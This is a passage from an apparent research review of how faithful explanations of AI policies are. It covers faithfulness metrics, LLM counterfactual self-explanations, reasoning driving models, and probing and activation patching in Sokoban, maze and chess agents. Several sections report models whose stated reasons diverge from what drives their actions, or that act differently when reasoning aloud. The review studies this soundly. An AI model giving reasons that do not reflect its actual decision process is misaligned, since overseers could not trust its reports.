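Shanklin and colleagues split a faithfulness measure into three parts: the changed inputs it compares with the original, the response it counts in the explanation's favour, and how it combines the results into one number. They rewrote eight published measures in this form. Some test whether an attribution's numbers predict the changes in score. Others test whether altering the named features changes the score, or whether keeping only those features preserves it.

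They argue that the measures assess different things. All of them require an explanation to be accurate about the model's behaviour, but an explanation such as "because of the ghost" could mean either that the ghost was enough to cause the turn or that the turn depended on the ghost. The right measure therefore depends on what people use the explanation for.

Their main example is the notice in which a US lender must give a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo divides the joint effect equally, so credit history and credit use get 2 each, and a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either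 credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4. If the figure for credit use is a mistake, the applicant has no reason to check it after reading the notice.

Ranking factors by their individual effects can also fail. If two problems are present and either is enough to trigger a penalty, removing just one doesn't remove the penalty, so the ranking would miss their effect. Deleting one of two ghosts can miss their effect on Pac-Man for the same reason.

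This analysis is convincing for behavioural faithfulness, but it doesn't extend to process faithfulness. By design, the framework includes only measures that compare a model's outputs on different inputs. Shanklin and colleagues mention another standard, on which an explanation is faithful if the model's internal computation runs through it. None of their eight measures can test this, whatever inputs or averaging rule are chosen.

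### Four claims in one edited image

Shanklin and colleagues do not analyze counterfactual explanations, but they suggest that a similar analysis may apply. The first step would be to decide what a counterfactual state is meant to show. Suppose an edited image removes a ghost and a cherry, and the agent goes right instead of left. The image could support at least four claims, and testing each one requires different runs of the policy. The results in the table are invented.

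| Claim | What to run | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent goes right in this state. | the edited image | 1 |
| No smaller edit sends it right. | every closer state | 0, because removing only the ghost is enough |
| Every change in the image was needed. | the image with each object restored in turn | ½, because restoring the cherry makes no difference |
| Removing a ghost usually changes the action. | the same deletion in 100 other states | 0.3, if the action changes in 30 |

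The same image can therefore be anywhere from completely unfaithful to perfectly faithful, depending on which claim is tested. Validity, the measure that Huber and colleagues reported for Atari games, covers only the first claim, but a viewer who concludes that the agent avoids ghosts is making the last one. Researchers who report a faithfulness score for edited states should therefore say which claim they tested. The table has no row for "The agent is afraid" because that is a process claim.

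### Do the scores detect unfaithful explanations?

One early test checked only whether an explanation depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew its saliency maps. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that hardly changes can't be explaining what the trained network learned. Maps based on simple gradients changed, but those from a popular method called guided backpropagation looked much the same even after the higher layers were random.

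The same test would work for generators of edited game screens. A researcher could record the play of an agent with random weights, train the generator on those recordings, and see whether it still removes ghosts from the images. If it does, the images reflect the game more than the agent. Passing the test would show only that the images depend on the agent's weights, and they could still misrepresent what its policy does.

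Two years later, Jacovi and Goldberg called for a graded notion of faithfulness. They argued that any explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, so it will be wrong for some inputs. A researcher who rejects a method over a single counterexample would therefore end up rejecting nearly every method. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input. But a graded score is helpful only if more faithful explanations get higher scores.

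Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, used language models with planted reasons to test whether metrics can tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. For a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?", they made two versions of a model, one with the false information that she is a researcher and the other with the false information that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no", for different reasons. "She is a researcher" is then a faithful explanation of the first model's answer and an unfaithful one of the second's. A good metric should give the faithful explanation the higher score.

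They tested seven metrics on two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with four kinds of question: facts, analogies, counting objects and multi-step reasoning. The table gives the share of pairs in which the faithful explanation got the higher score, for five of the metrics and two of the kinds of question.

| Metric | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Analogies, Qwen | Analogies, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
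| Replace the reasoning with dots and see if the answer shifts | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Reword the reasoning and see if the answer holds | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Compare the input words behind the answer and the reasoning | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| See if the explanation helps another model predict the answer | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Insert a word and see if the explanation mentions its effect | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

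No metric beat the chance level of 0.5 on every task with both models. The rewording metric was the most reliable and significantly beat chance in five of eight tests. On questions that needed several steps, no metric did significantly better than chance. The dots metric seemed to do very well on one model's answers about facts but worse than chance on the other's.

The last two metrics in the table probably score near zero because they often produce ties, not because they rate the unfaithful explanation higher. They give yes-or-no verdicts, which will often be the same for both explanations, and Zaman and Srivastava count a tie as a failure. When they used a yes-or-no version of the dots metric, its score on facts fell from 0.82 to 0.01. This is a good practical reason to grade faithfulness by degree.

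Planting a reason also didn't always make the model use it. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava measured how predictable the two explanations were to each model. For analogies, the supposedly faithful explanation was the more predictable one less than half the time, so these results are weak evidence about the metrics.

Even where the planting worked, the two models answer some other questions differently, such as whether Rihanna is a lawyer. The experiment therefore tests whether metrics detect a difference in reasons that also shows up in other answers. It doesn't test whether they could distinguish two models that give the same answer to every question.

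### Asking the model what would have changed its answer

A user can ask a language model directly for a counterfactual, without using a separate generator. The model might reply that it would have predicted a low risk of heart disease if the patient's blood pressure had been 110. This reply is another output of the model, and it may not describe how the model made its prediction. We can check the claim by giving the model the same case with the blood pressure changed to 110.

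Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, did this with seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each case had only two to four features, which for houses were the floor area and the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The researchers collected each model's answer to every possible combination, between 1,600 and 1,936 cases per task, so they knew the smallest edit that would change the model's answer.

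They then asked the model to revise each case so that it would have given the other answer. To measure the size of an edit, they divided the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averaged the results. An edit's *excess distance* is its size minus the size of the smallest edit that works. The table shows the lowest and highest results among the seven models. Excess distance covers only edits that worked.

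| Task | Edits that work, plain request | Excess distance | Edits that work, smallest edit requested | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 89–100% | 0.06–0.16 | 10–67% | 0.01–0.03 |
| House prices | 78–100% | 0.30–0.42 | 10–40% | 0.01–0.07 |
| Heart disease | 91–100% | 0.19–0.50 | 19–34% | 0.01–0.07 |

Without further instructions, the models nearly always gave edits that changed the answer but were far larger than necessary. When o3 had to turn a cheap house into an expensive one, it chose the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, in 46% of cases. Such an edit reveals almost nothing about the point at which the model's answer switches from cheap to expensive. When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest edit that would change the answer, the models usually made one that was too small to do so. They found the exact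 smallest edit in 2.9% of cases without that instruction and 14.9% with it.

A likely reason for the failures is that the models didn't try to predict their own answers. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces for house prices and found no attempt to work out what it would answer. The model often treated the decision as some other system's. Telling it to predict its own answer, with a six-step plan, raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. Unstable answers don't explain the failures. For one model, 91% of the income edits that had failed also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Poor arithmetic can't explain all the failures either, because o3 always picked the closest of four cases in a separate test.

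An edit that changes the model's answer needn't reflect self-knowledge either. Anyone who knows that large houses cost more could propose a mansion, and the edit would work on nearly any competent model. Small edits are a better test, because models that agree about mansions may disagree about a house near the cutoff.

### Larger models and better prompts

Two other studies reached similar conclusions. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, report that models sometimes struggle to produce a counterfactual, and that when they do, their predictions often disagree with it. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, also found that models' counterfactuals don't always change their predictions, although the models' explanations largely agreed with human judgement. Mayne and colleagues say this earlier work found mostly valid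 edits, which is more favourable than the studies' own descriptions.

Larger models succeed more often at writing counterfactuals, at least for short texts. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from two families to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the models' own classification would flip. The share of edits that worked rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Mayne and colleagues had seen no clear link between a model's general ability and its success, but they compared models from different companies and knew the smallest edit that would work. Kalyvas and colleagues measured only how much of the text stayed the same, so their larger models may still change more than necessary.

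Kalyvas and colleagues asked models to name the key evidence for their answer and then edit it. The edits became smaller and fell more often on words that people had marked as important, but fewer of them changed the answer. A prompt can therefore make explanations more plausible but less valid. Kalyvas and colleagues call the share of edits that change the answer "faithfulness", although it tests only the claim that a particular edit changes a particular answer.

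A self-explanation can be useful even if it gets the exact point at which the model's answer would change wrong. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues found that observers consistently predicted a model's behaviour better with its explanations than without them. For example, someone who learns that a model considers blood pressure can predict many of its answers without knowing the threshold it uses.

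### Training a model to predict itself

Mayne and colleagues pointed out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting its own answers. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that can supply training that does. It samples 30 responses to each of many real prompts and looks for unexpected behaviour. An AI investigator then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

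In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a short function called randomNum(max, min), giving the wrong range of results in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, the model made the error in 1 of 30. The explanation is that the original names misled the model by suggesting a range that the arithmetic doesn't produce.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change the behaviour. The answer is yes if the edit moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it moved the rate by at most 15. Models trained on these questions got better at predicting their own behaviour in new investigations. They also got better at a task they hadn't been trained on, saying whether removing a hint from the prompt would change their answer.

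So poor self-prediction is at least partly a matter of training. But judging an edit that someone else proposes is easier than finding the smallest one. Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments can test, and explicitly exclude claims about internal computation. They don't claim that the models introspect. A model could learn general rules about which edits matter to systems like it, as an outside expert could.

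### Cars that write out their reasons

Some robots and driving systems write an explanation before each action. Such a driving policy receives camera images, describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names it and then outputs a path for the car. If the path comes from the text, the text is part of the decision process.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of faithfulness in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*. Reasoning is *mechanistically* faithful if the action is computed through the text. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must plan a right turn, whatever the image shows. Reasoning is *behaviourally* faithful if the image, text and path are merely consistent with one another. This sense is narrower than the one defined earlier, which concerns what a policy does across inputs.

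They measure the fit with five checks. The description must match the image, the justification must follow from the description, and the named manoeuvre must follow from the justification. The path must then match both the manoeuvre and the justification. With R = 1 for a check that succeeds and R = 0 for one that fails, the overall result is the product

F = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅,

so a single failure makes F zero.

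Foutter and colleagues prove that mechanistically faithful reasoning always passes, but that mechanistically unfaithful reasoning can pass too. For example, two policies facing a fallen tree might both write "A tree blocks the lane, so I will change lanes" and then change lanes. The first plans its path from the text, while the second plans its path directly from the image and writes the text separately.

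| Test | Path planned from the text | Path planned from the image |
|---|---|---|
| Do the text and the path agree? | yes | yes |
| Remove the tree from the image | new text, car goes straight on | new text, car goes straight on |
| Keep the tree, rewrite the text as "keep lane" | car keeps its lane | car changes lanes |

Neither checking consistency nor editing the image can distinguish the two policies. Foutter and colleagues use the removal of an obstruction as an example of what faithful reasoning requires, but this test shows only that the manoeuvre depends on the tree. Rewriting the text does distinguish them, because the text is an intermediate step that an experimenter can set directly.

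The proof that consistency is necessary also assumes that each step follows from the one before in the ordinary meaning of the words. A policy might always write "turn left" before turning right, and turn left if someone changed the text to "turn right". The text would then control the car but fail the consistency check. So inconsistent text is good evidence of unfaithfulness only if the policy uses words in their normal sense, which is likely but not certain for models trained on human language.

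### Better driving without better reasons

In a preliminary study, Foutter and colleagues tested a driving model called Alpamayo on 200 scenes, before and after a round of reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the written reasoning had changed and whether it matched the scene, and the researchers compared each version's planned path with an expert's. The later version often planned a better path even when its reasoning was the same or worse. The link between the reasoning and the path was weak and inconclusive.

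This result suggests, but doesn't prove, that the path doesn't depend entirely on the text. Training changed the whole network, so it may have changed how the policy turns the same words into a path. The annotator may also have judged reasoning to be better when it doesn't help the car.

Foutter and colleagues then trained another driving model with a reward for passing the five checks. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, 61% of its outputs passed all five, compared with 43% for a version trained only to match expert paths. Its path error was about 4% higher. Google's Gemini model judged the outputs, and the critic that gave the reward had also learned from Gemini's judgements. The driving model may therefore have learned what Gemini rates as consistent, although Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87% to 95% of examples, depending on the check.

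Finally, they used an image generator to add hazards, such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists, to 66 scenes. They checked for a suitable response in the reasoning, in the path, and in both together, where the path had to act on the hazard stated in the reasoning.

| Model | Reasoning responds | Path responds | Both, in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for consistency | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
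| Trained only on paths | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

Foutter and colleagues describe the result in the last column as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo. With 66 scenes, that is about five successes against three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The model trained for consistency planned a suitable path in 21 scenes but gave suitable reasoning in only 12. In at least nine scenes, then, the planned path responded to the hazard but the stated reasoning did not. The image seems to influence the path without going through the stated reasons, even in the model trained to avoid this. Foutter and colleagues treat the results only as a rough indication, since none of the models had trained on generated images.

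### Taking the reasons away

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, changed the text itself. Their agent follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. The main model, Qwen3-8B, can write out its reasoning first or decide immediately.

When Mendi and Bent cut the model's reasoning short, many of its decisions changed, and even more changed when they replaced the missing part with meaningless filler of the same length. Much of the effect came from disrupting the usual format, which pushed the model towards its habit of speaking almost every time. Compared with filler, the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions back towards the original ones. The decisions therefore depended on the content of the reasoning, but only modestly, and the cut alone would have exaggerated the effect.

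They also tried rewarding the agent when its completed reasoning led to a different decision than a shortened version did. This didn't make its decisions depend more on the content of the reasoning. The agent could earn the reward even if its decisions depended only on whether some reasoning was present.

An agent may also behave differently when it explains itself. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B spoke at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning, that fell to 23%, but the share of moments when it should have spoken and didn't rose from 3% to 58%. A version trained to decide immediately did better than either, but got much worse when Mendi and Bent made it reason first. A developer who turned on that version's reasoning to find out how it decides would be studying a different policy from the one in use.

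## Evidence from inside the policy network

Researchers can test a driving policy's written reasoning by rewriting it. Most policies write no text, but they have intermediate steps between the observation and the action. Each layer of a network turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Researchers can read these activations while the agent plays, and can also overwrite them.

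### Reading and overwriting activations

To find out what information the activations contain, researchers usually train a *probe*, a small separate model that predicts a quantity from them. A linear probe has a list of weights wₖ for each possible answer k. It computes the score wₖ·g for each answer, where g is the list of activations, and picks the answer with the highest score. If the probe predicts well on new data, the activations contain information about that quantity in a simple form.

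A policy network may not use the information that probes find in its activations. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, studied robot policies that receive camera images and a written instruction. Probes could tell different kinds of instruction apart with over 99% accuracy. Yet when the researchers told one policy, π0.5, *not* to do a task, it completed the task in 96.7% of 30 trials, compared with 86.7% when they told it to do the task. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found a similar mismatch in another robot policy, GR00T N1.7. For instructions about directions, the size of the change in activations was a poor guide to the size of the change in the robot's actions.

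Researchers test whether a network uses some piece of information by changing its activations and checking whether the action changes. They can set activations to zero (*ablation*), add a chosen pattern to them, or replace them with activations from another input (*activation patching*). The screen stays the same in all three cases, so any change in the action comes from the change inside the network.

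### A plan inside a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in planner or model of the rules. Its network has three layers, runs through them three times before each move, and keeps a memory between moves.

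Such an agent might plan its pushes, or it might have learned many reactions that work well. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

They first trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, which way the agent would next push a box off that square, if at all. Other probes predicted from which side the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe read only the 32 activations at the square's position in one layer. These probes did far better than probes that read the board directly, so they weren't simply computing the agent's future moves themselves. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

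Bush and colleagues also gave the agent more time by making it stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, and the decoded routes came to match its later behaviour more closely. In some levels, the probes first decoded a short route that was blocked and then a longer one that worked. This suggests that the agent evaluates its plans, but most of the evidence for this consists of such examples.

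Finally, they overwrote the plan. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the weights for the direction they wanted to the activations at the start of the long route. The intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates for 200 levels of each kind, and for random patterns of similar size.

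| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | Same, random pattern | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Some random patterns also diverted the agent, and their success rates varied widely. But the probe's patterns worked much more often, especially in the last layer.

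### Moving a box and overwriting the plan

Suppose someone instead edits the board by moving a box to the other side of the room, and the agent's next move changes from "up" to "left". An agent that plans would do this, but so would one that reacts to the position of the nearest box.

| Experiment | Agent that follows a stored plan | Agent that only reacts to the board |
|---|---|---|
| Move a box | next move changes | next move changes |
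| Keep the board, overwrite the plan | takes the other route | keeps to its route |

A probe might find future moves even in the reactive agent, because the current board helps to predict them. But if the agent's moves don't depend on that information, overwriting it should not change them.

The real experiment is a little less clear-cut than the table, because Bush and colleagues added the "never" pattern again at every step. This may only have marked some squares as out of bounds, which an agent without a plan might also avoid. However, in the examples they show, the decoded plan switched to the long route even though they had set a direction for only its first square. That is easier to explain if the agent works out a route.

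The overwriting experiment shows that the plan affects the agent's moves, but it does not show which facts about the board affect the plan. Finding that out requires editing the board. Bush and colleagues also made walls appear and disappear and added boxes and targets, and they found examples of the agent adapting its plan.

Combining an edit with a probe can also reveal effects that a counterfactual explanation would miss. If someone moves a target, the agent may change only the last few pushes of its plan and still make the same next move. A search for counterfactual states would therefore discard this edit, but the change in the decoded plan would show that the target matters.

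### How the network builds its plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined another agent with the same design and found that they could read its plan without probes. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one activation per square. In one channel, for example, a high value on a square means a box on that square will move right. Taufeeque and colleagues classified 59 channels as parts of the plan and couldn't interpret 21 of the others.

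Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of solved levels by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Since there are more path channels, the researchers also did this to a random 37 of them, which reduced the share by 41.3%.

Taufeeque and colleagues then tried to make the agent take a different action. Changing the channels for the agent's own movement worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% when they used a probe's pattern. They explain that probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore predict an agent's moves well without reliably identifying which activations produce them.

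They also traced how the weights build the plan. Some weights extend a route square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it. Where two routes for a box compete, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains active. When the researchers cut the connections between two competing channels, both routes stayed active.

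The agent tends to prefer shorter routes, but according to Taufeeque and colleagues, its path channels don't record length. Routes grow by a few squares at a time, and the agent usually takes the shorter one because it connects a box to a target first. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The counterfactual explanation "It would have gone the other way if this route had been longer" might therefore be true, but a reader would probably infer from it, wrongly, that the agent compares the lengths of the routes.

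Agents with similar results can also build their plans at different times. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applied Bush and colleagues' probes to new Sokoban agents. At the start of a level, a four-layer agent had a more complete plan than a two-layer agent, but the two-layer agent caught up over the next few moves. Both solved nearly the same share of levels, so their success rates alone would not have revealed the difference.

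### A maze agent and its cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. They predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, using three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the corner. Always guessing that it would is 71.4% accurate.

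They then looked at 128 channels about halfway through the network, which together hold 32,768 activations, and found 11 that seemed to track the cheese's position. Setting a single activation in one of these 11 channels to a high value often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze, even past the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the agent's usual path to the corner.

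Mini and colleagues measured their control over the agent with a score based on the probability of each step on the direct path to the chosen place. The score averaged 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all eleven. Putting the cheese itself in the chosen place worked better than either, so they concluded that the network has other ways of tracking the cheese. Editing the input can thus show how large an effect an internal account has to explain. Some of the gap, however, may arise because activations set by hand differ from any that real cheese would produce.

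Mini and colleagues describe the network as pursuing goals, and they call the change in its activations when cheese is added to a maze a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector made the agent less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it a second time had no effect. If the vector represented how much the agent "wants" cheese, adding more of it should probably have made the agent more likely to go to it. They also report that subtracting the vector often has the same effect as stopping the network from detecting cheese at that location, which is a simpler description and involves no motives.

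### Look-ahead in a chess network

An internal experiment can also start from an input edit. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine that normally combines a network with a search program for trying out moves. They removed the search program to find out whether the network looks ahead to future moves by itself.

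The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. For each puzzle, they made many small changes to the board, such as adding or removing a piece. They kept the changes that strongly affected the stronger network's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. Such a change probably matters for reasons that only deeper analysis would reveal. They then ran the stronger network on the original board, but replaced its activations for one square with those from the altered board.

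In these puzzles, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. Replacing the activations for the square where the player's second move would end greatly reduced the probability of the correct first move. In the tenth layer, the average effect was large enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move ends, the other squares mattered much less. A probe also predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

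This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead in such puzzles. But Jenner and colleagues chose difficult positions that the network solves correctly, and they didn't test whether it compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found evidence that the network considers several lines and processes positions up to seven moves ahead, though this depends heavily on the position.

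Even when a network looks ahead, its final move may come from something else. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same network would choose at an intermediate layer if the later layers did nothing. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final layer chose another. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles, the network still seemed to be looking ahead.

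The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and the network usually replaced the correct move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its later layers favour safe play. When they shifted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved.

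In these puzzles, the network appears to look ahead but to choose its move some other way. Someone who has found a process inside an agent therefore still has to check whether it produced the action they want to explain.

### A robot arm that repeats a movement

Researchers can also conclude too much from interventions inside a network. Grant and colleagues recorded the activations of the robot policy π0.5 during one task, then inserted them into two late layers while the policy was running with a different scene and instruction. In simulation, its movements resembled those of the recorded task 99.6% of the time. A real robot arm switched to the recorded task's behavior in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It never did so in 49 trials without the inserted activations.

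The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position during the recording. With the inserted activations, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials. Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy stores movements tied to fixed positions. This would explain why such policies often fail when someone moves an object slightly.

But a policy that locates the object every time would probably behave the same way in this experiment. Its late layers would contain the position where it had found the object, and replaying them would send the arm back there. Without the inserted activations, the arm did go to the moved object. To find out whether the normal policy follows objects, researchers have to move the objects without changing the network. Grant and colleagues cite a simulated benchmark that did this, in which π0.5 succeeded at most 38% of the time. The weakness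 is therefore real, but moving the objects gives better evidence for it than inserting activations does.

### Several explanations of one network

The same-function argument is that two networks can act alike but work differently. Even when researchers look inside a network, more than one account of how it works may fit what they find.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to calculate this, such as checking that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then output 1 if either is true. The network had just two hidden layers of three units each, so the researchers could test every candidate explanation of the kinds they considered.

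Researchers found many parts of a network that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly without the rest, and several consistent ways to interpret what the units in such a part were computing. When they tested two different algorithms by intervening on the network, both passed perfectly, and each fitted the network in more than one place.

Anyone can read this network's weights, so its arithmetic is known, but it is unclear which simpler description best summarises them. Méloux and colleagues suggest that people may not always need a unique explanation, if the one they have lets them predict or control the network. If people do need one, researchers could use stricter criteria or require several kinds of evidence to agree.

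It is unclear how serious the problem is for larger networks. XOR has only four possible inputs, whereas a Sokoban agent can encounter a vast number of boards, any of which could expose a wrong explanation. But a larger network also has more places where a wrong explanation might fit by chance. The account of the Sokoban plan is fairly well supported because it is based on the weights as well as on interventions, and Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main mechanisms in four other networks.

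### Networks that compensate for missing parts

Ablation can also mislead researchers about which parts matter. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled attention layers in a language model with 7 billion parameters while it completed factual statements. In their examples, a later layer then contributed more to the answer, partly making up for the loss.

Suppose a layer adds 3 points to the score of the correct answer. When a researcher disables it, a later layer's contribution rises from 1 point to 3. The score falls by only 1 point, so the disabled layer seems to matter a third as much as it does. McGrath and colleagues compared each layer's own contribution with the effect of disabling it. For most layers and prompts, the effect of disabling the layer was smaller, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since disabling a layer can also disrupt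 later ones.

Policies may have a problem similar to that of backup causes. Grant and colleagues disabled single features of robot policies and found no effect on success in 28% to 92% of cases, depending on the model. The policies may not have used those features, or other features may have carried the same information. Disabling several features together could help distinguish between these explanations, as could holding the later layers at their original values so that they can't compensate.

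Nobody has yet fully explained a large network in this way. Even the detailed Sokoban study describes its result as partial. At least one research team has turned to testable tasks that bear on the safety of today's models, a more pragmatic approach described in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. But researchers don't need a complete account of a network to support a claim about one process in it. To show that a stored plan guides a Sokoban agent's pushes, for example, they don't have to know what all 96 channels do.

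### Swapping internal states between two inputs

Researchers can use a counterfactual state to test a proposed process by transferring part of the network's internal state from one input to another. This is an *interchange intervention*, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) credits to Geiger and colleagues. Researchers start with a proposed algorithm and a guess about which activations correspond to each of its steps. They run the network on one input, but give the chosen activations the values they have on a second input. They then make the same swap in the algorithm and check whether its output matches the network's.

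The two mechanisms for avoiding ghosts produce the same action at every distance D and speed v. One agent retreats if the predicted distance, D − 1 − v, is 0 or less, and the other retreats if D is at most the threshold, v + 1. The table shows what happens when a researcher swaps the number each agent calculates.

| What the researcher runs | Agent that predicts the distance | Agent that uses a threshold |
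|---|---|---|
| Original state: D = 4, v = 1 | prediction 2, advance | threshold 2, advance |
| Counterfactual state: D = 2, v = 1 | prediction 0, retreat | threshold 2, retreat |
| Original state with the number from the counterfactual state | prediction 0, retreat | threshold 2, advance |

Both agents retreat in the counterfactual state, so that state alone can't distinguish them. The swap distinguishes them because the predicted distance depends on where the ghost is and the threshold doesn't.

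Whether a swap distinguishes the two agents depends on the edit and the activations chosen. If the counterfactual state changed the ghost's speed from 1 to 3 instead, the prediction would be 0 and the threshold 4, and both agents would retreat after the swap. Both would also retreat if the researcher swapped activations that already contained the finished decision. Researchers therefore use many pairs of inputs and calculate the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree, which *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses as its measure of faithfulness.

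Unlike faithfulness scores based on inputs and outputs, this measure can count against a proposed process even when the behaviour fits perfectly. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network that always produces the right output but doesn't always respond to swaps as the proposed algorithm predicts. A perfect score is less conclusive, since Méloux and colleagues tested two XOR algorithms and both achieved one.

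In 200 mazes, Mini and colleagues replaced the activations of the eleven cheese channels with those from another maze and looked at the agent's most likely action at the point where the paths to the cheese and the corner divide. That action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's position, but if they carried nothing else, the action should never have changed when the cheese was in the same place.

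Researchers can also train a network to pass such tests. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a way to make a network's internal structure match a chosen algorithm. This method could produce agents whose decision processes are known, and user studies would need such agents to test whether people learn how an agent decides.

For the Pac-Man agent that turns away from a ghost, researchers could compare the original screen with the edited one, which has no ghost. They would look for activations that seem to represent danger and copy them from the screen with the ghost into the screen without it. If the agent then turned away from the empty corridor, those activations would contain something that causes the turn. They might still represent only the presence of a ghost. The evidence that they represent danger would be stronger if they also responded to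 other things that can kill the agent, and if copying them in made it avoid the places where those things appear.
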